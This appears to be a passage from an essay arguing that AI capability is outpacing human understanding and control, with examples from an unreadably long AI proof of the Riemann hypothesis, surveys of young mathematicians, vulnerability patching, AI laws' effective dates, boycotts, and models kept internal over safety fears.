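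Buzzard said afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Markianos's *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions* (2026) is about the October release, but its title fits this proof even better. The proof is a clear case of lost understanding, but it is still being used. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without the assumption.

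Machine checking therefore weakens one premise of the economic objection, that putting an innovation to use takes some minimum time. Mathematicians can start relying on a result within a day, long before anyone understands it. But this works only where people can state exactly what they want proved. A proof checker can't confirm that a medicine is safe or that a reorganised office will run better.

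AI also helps people check each other's work. Another attempt to prove the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written himself, went online the same day as Alpöge's proof. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

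So far AI has helped less with understanding. Alpöge first said that a written version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he thought most of them were probably unnecessary. If he is right, AI may be able to shorten the proof greatly, and people could then learn from it.

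The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to give less credit for being first with a proof and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding better proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues see great value in carefully putting existing mathematics into Lean, but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

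### Young mathematicians

Understanding proofs takes trained people, and some of them are thinking of leaving. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) adds that only 9% had become more likely to stay and that 77% felt less motivated to do research.

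Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, so the mood may have worsened since. But the survey was voluntary, and worried people had more reason to fill it in. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.

Avoiding AI is not why these mathematicians have fallen behind. Among survey respondents who described how they used it, 85% used it to search the literature and 68% to look for mistakes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 1,225 recent papers whose authors reported using AI to help construct proofs. Yet 55% of the survey respondents who rated AI tools for research disliked using them.

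Many people pay for AI tools despite their reluctance to use them. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those using AI in their research bought their own subscriptions, and that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month. It attributes this mostly to fear of losing the race to publish. Customers' reluctance may therefore do little to slow innovation, since people will pay for a tool they dislike if their rivals have it.

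Some respondents also said they had stopped talking about unfinished work, because a colleague might give the problem to an AI and solve it first. If young mathematicians share less and more of them leave, fewer people will be able to make sense of new proofs, and the gap in understanding will widen even if AI gets no faster.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In software security, too, AI can find vulnerabilities faster than people can confirm and patch them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because many of them had been discovered only weeks earlier and people had to confirm the serious ones before reporting them.

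Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was much quicker. Its February release, Firefox 148, fixed 22 flaws found by an earlier Claude model. Eight weeks later, Firefox 150 fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla has paid security engineers and a regular release schedule, while many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. Its record shows that a well-staffed team can handle a twelvefold increase in flaws to fix, but is little evidence of whether other teams can.

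A patch also protects only those who install it. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but a hospital or factory may have to test a patch before interrupting a machine to install it. Finding or even fixing flaws faster does little to shorten that part of the delay.

### Laws that take effect later

The last column below shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would become before each rule takes effect, if their length keeps doubling every 131 days, the rate METR has measured.

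| Rule | Signed or proposed | Takes effect | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.6-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 7-fold |
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 | about 17-fold |
| Global framework urged by the UN Secretary-General | November 2026 | No date; he wants it developed within a year | 7-fold in that year |

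AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis between the signing of New York's law and the date it takes effect. Still, that one-year gap is short compared with the decades of delay in William Ogburn's example of factory injuries.

A law can still be up to date when it takes effect. As The Paypers described in November, the New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those duties apply to new and old models alike. A law that listed dangerous abilities would become outdated sooner, because legislators would have to guess them in advance.

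Legislators chose some of the delay. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while the other states chose to give companies longer to prepare. AI could help officials read the reports they receive, but it would not bring forward a date written into a law. People keep using the technology in the meantime, so the delay is mostly a case of lost control, which belongs in the same category as lost understanding.

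### Refusing to use AI

Firms that are slow to adopt AI often want it but haven't worked out how to use it, while some other institutions have decided against it. Education Week reported that in September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

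The districts had little good evidence to go on. A Stanford review covered by Education Week in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Waiting for better evidence is a teaching decision and doesn't show that students or teachers were unable to keep up.

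Some mathematicians want their profession to refuse AI as well. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes a mathematician named Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", which would reserve jobs for people who avoid AI and give more credit to papers written without it. According to the post, it is unclear whether such papers could cite results that did use AI. The Riemann proof makes this problem harder to avoid, because a mathematician who rejected it would have to keep treating many later theorems as unproved.

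This kind of refusal slows use while invention continues. The two school districts teach about 1.3 million students, just over 0.1% of the people who use AI. OpenAI's model solved most of its problems from a single prompt, so a boycott by mathematics departments would hardly have affected its work.

### When refusal would also slow invention

Refusing to use AI affects its developers if it costs them enough revenue. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its sales, its operating loss would rise from $0.6 billion to at most $2.3 billion a quarter, based on its third-quarter figures. The company could cover losses of that size for years with the cash it held before its share sale. A boycott would have to be much larger, or frighten investors, to stop the next model.

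Governments can do more by withholding what developers need. In late November, Radar Digital reported that Queensland had suspended the licence for an A$32 billion data centre that would host Anthropic. One suspension may only move the data centre elsewhere, but many at once would leave developers short of computing power, no matter how much money they had.

A government could also forbid AI development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would directly slow invention by American companies if the government could enforce it, though developers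 in China could continue.

Public opinion may make such laws more likely. In an AP-NORC poll in October, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. But many people who hold that view may use AI themselves, so the poll is better evidence of how they might vote than of what they will buy.

Companies can also refuse to release what they have made. Markianos and Lindsey Choo reported in September that OpenAI had cancelled a new model over safety fears. On 24 November Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

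Here the public falls behind because nobody outside the company can adopt the technology. Invention need not slow while employees can still use the model. It would slow if the company also barred its staff from using the model or halted training, as some insiders want, or if sales of older models could no longer fund the next one.

Among these cases, a model that a company keeps for internal use comes closest to progress without human involvement. But employees still direct the work, and outside customers and investors pay for it, mostly without knowing what the newest model can do.
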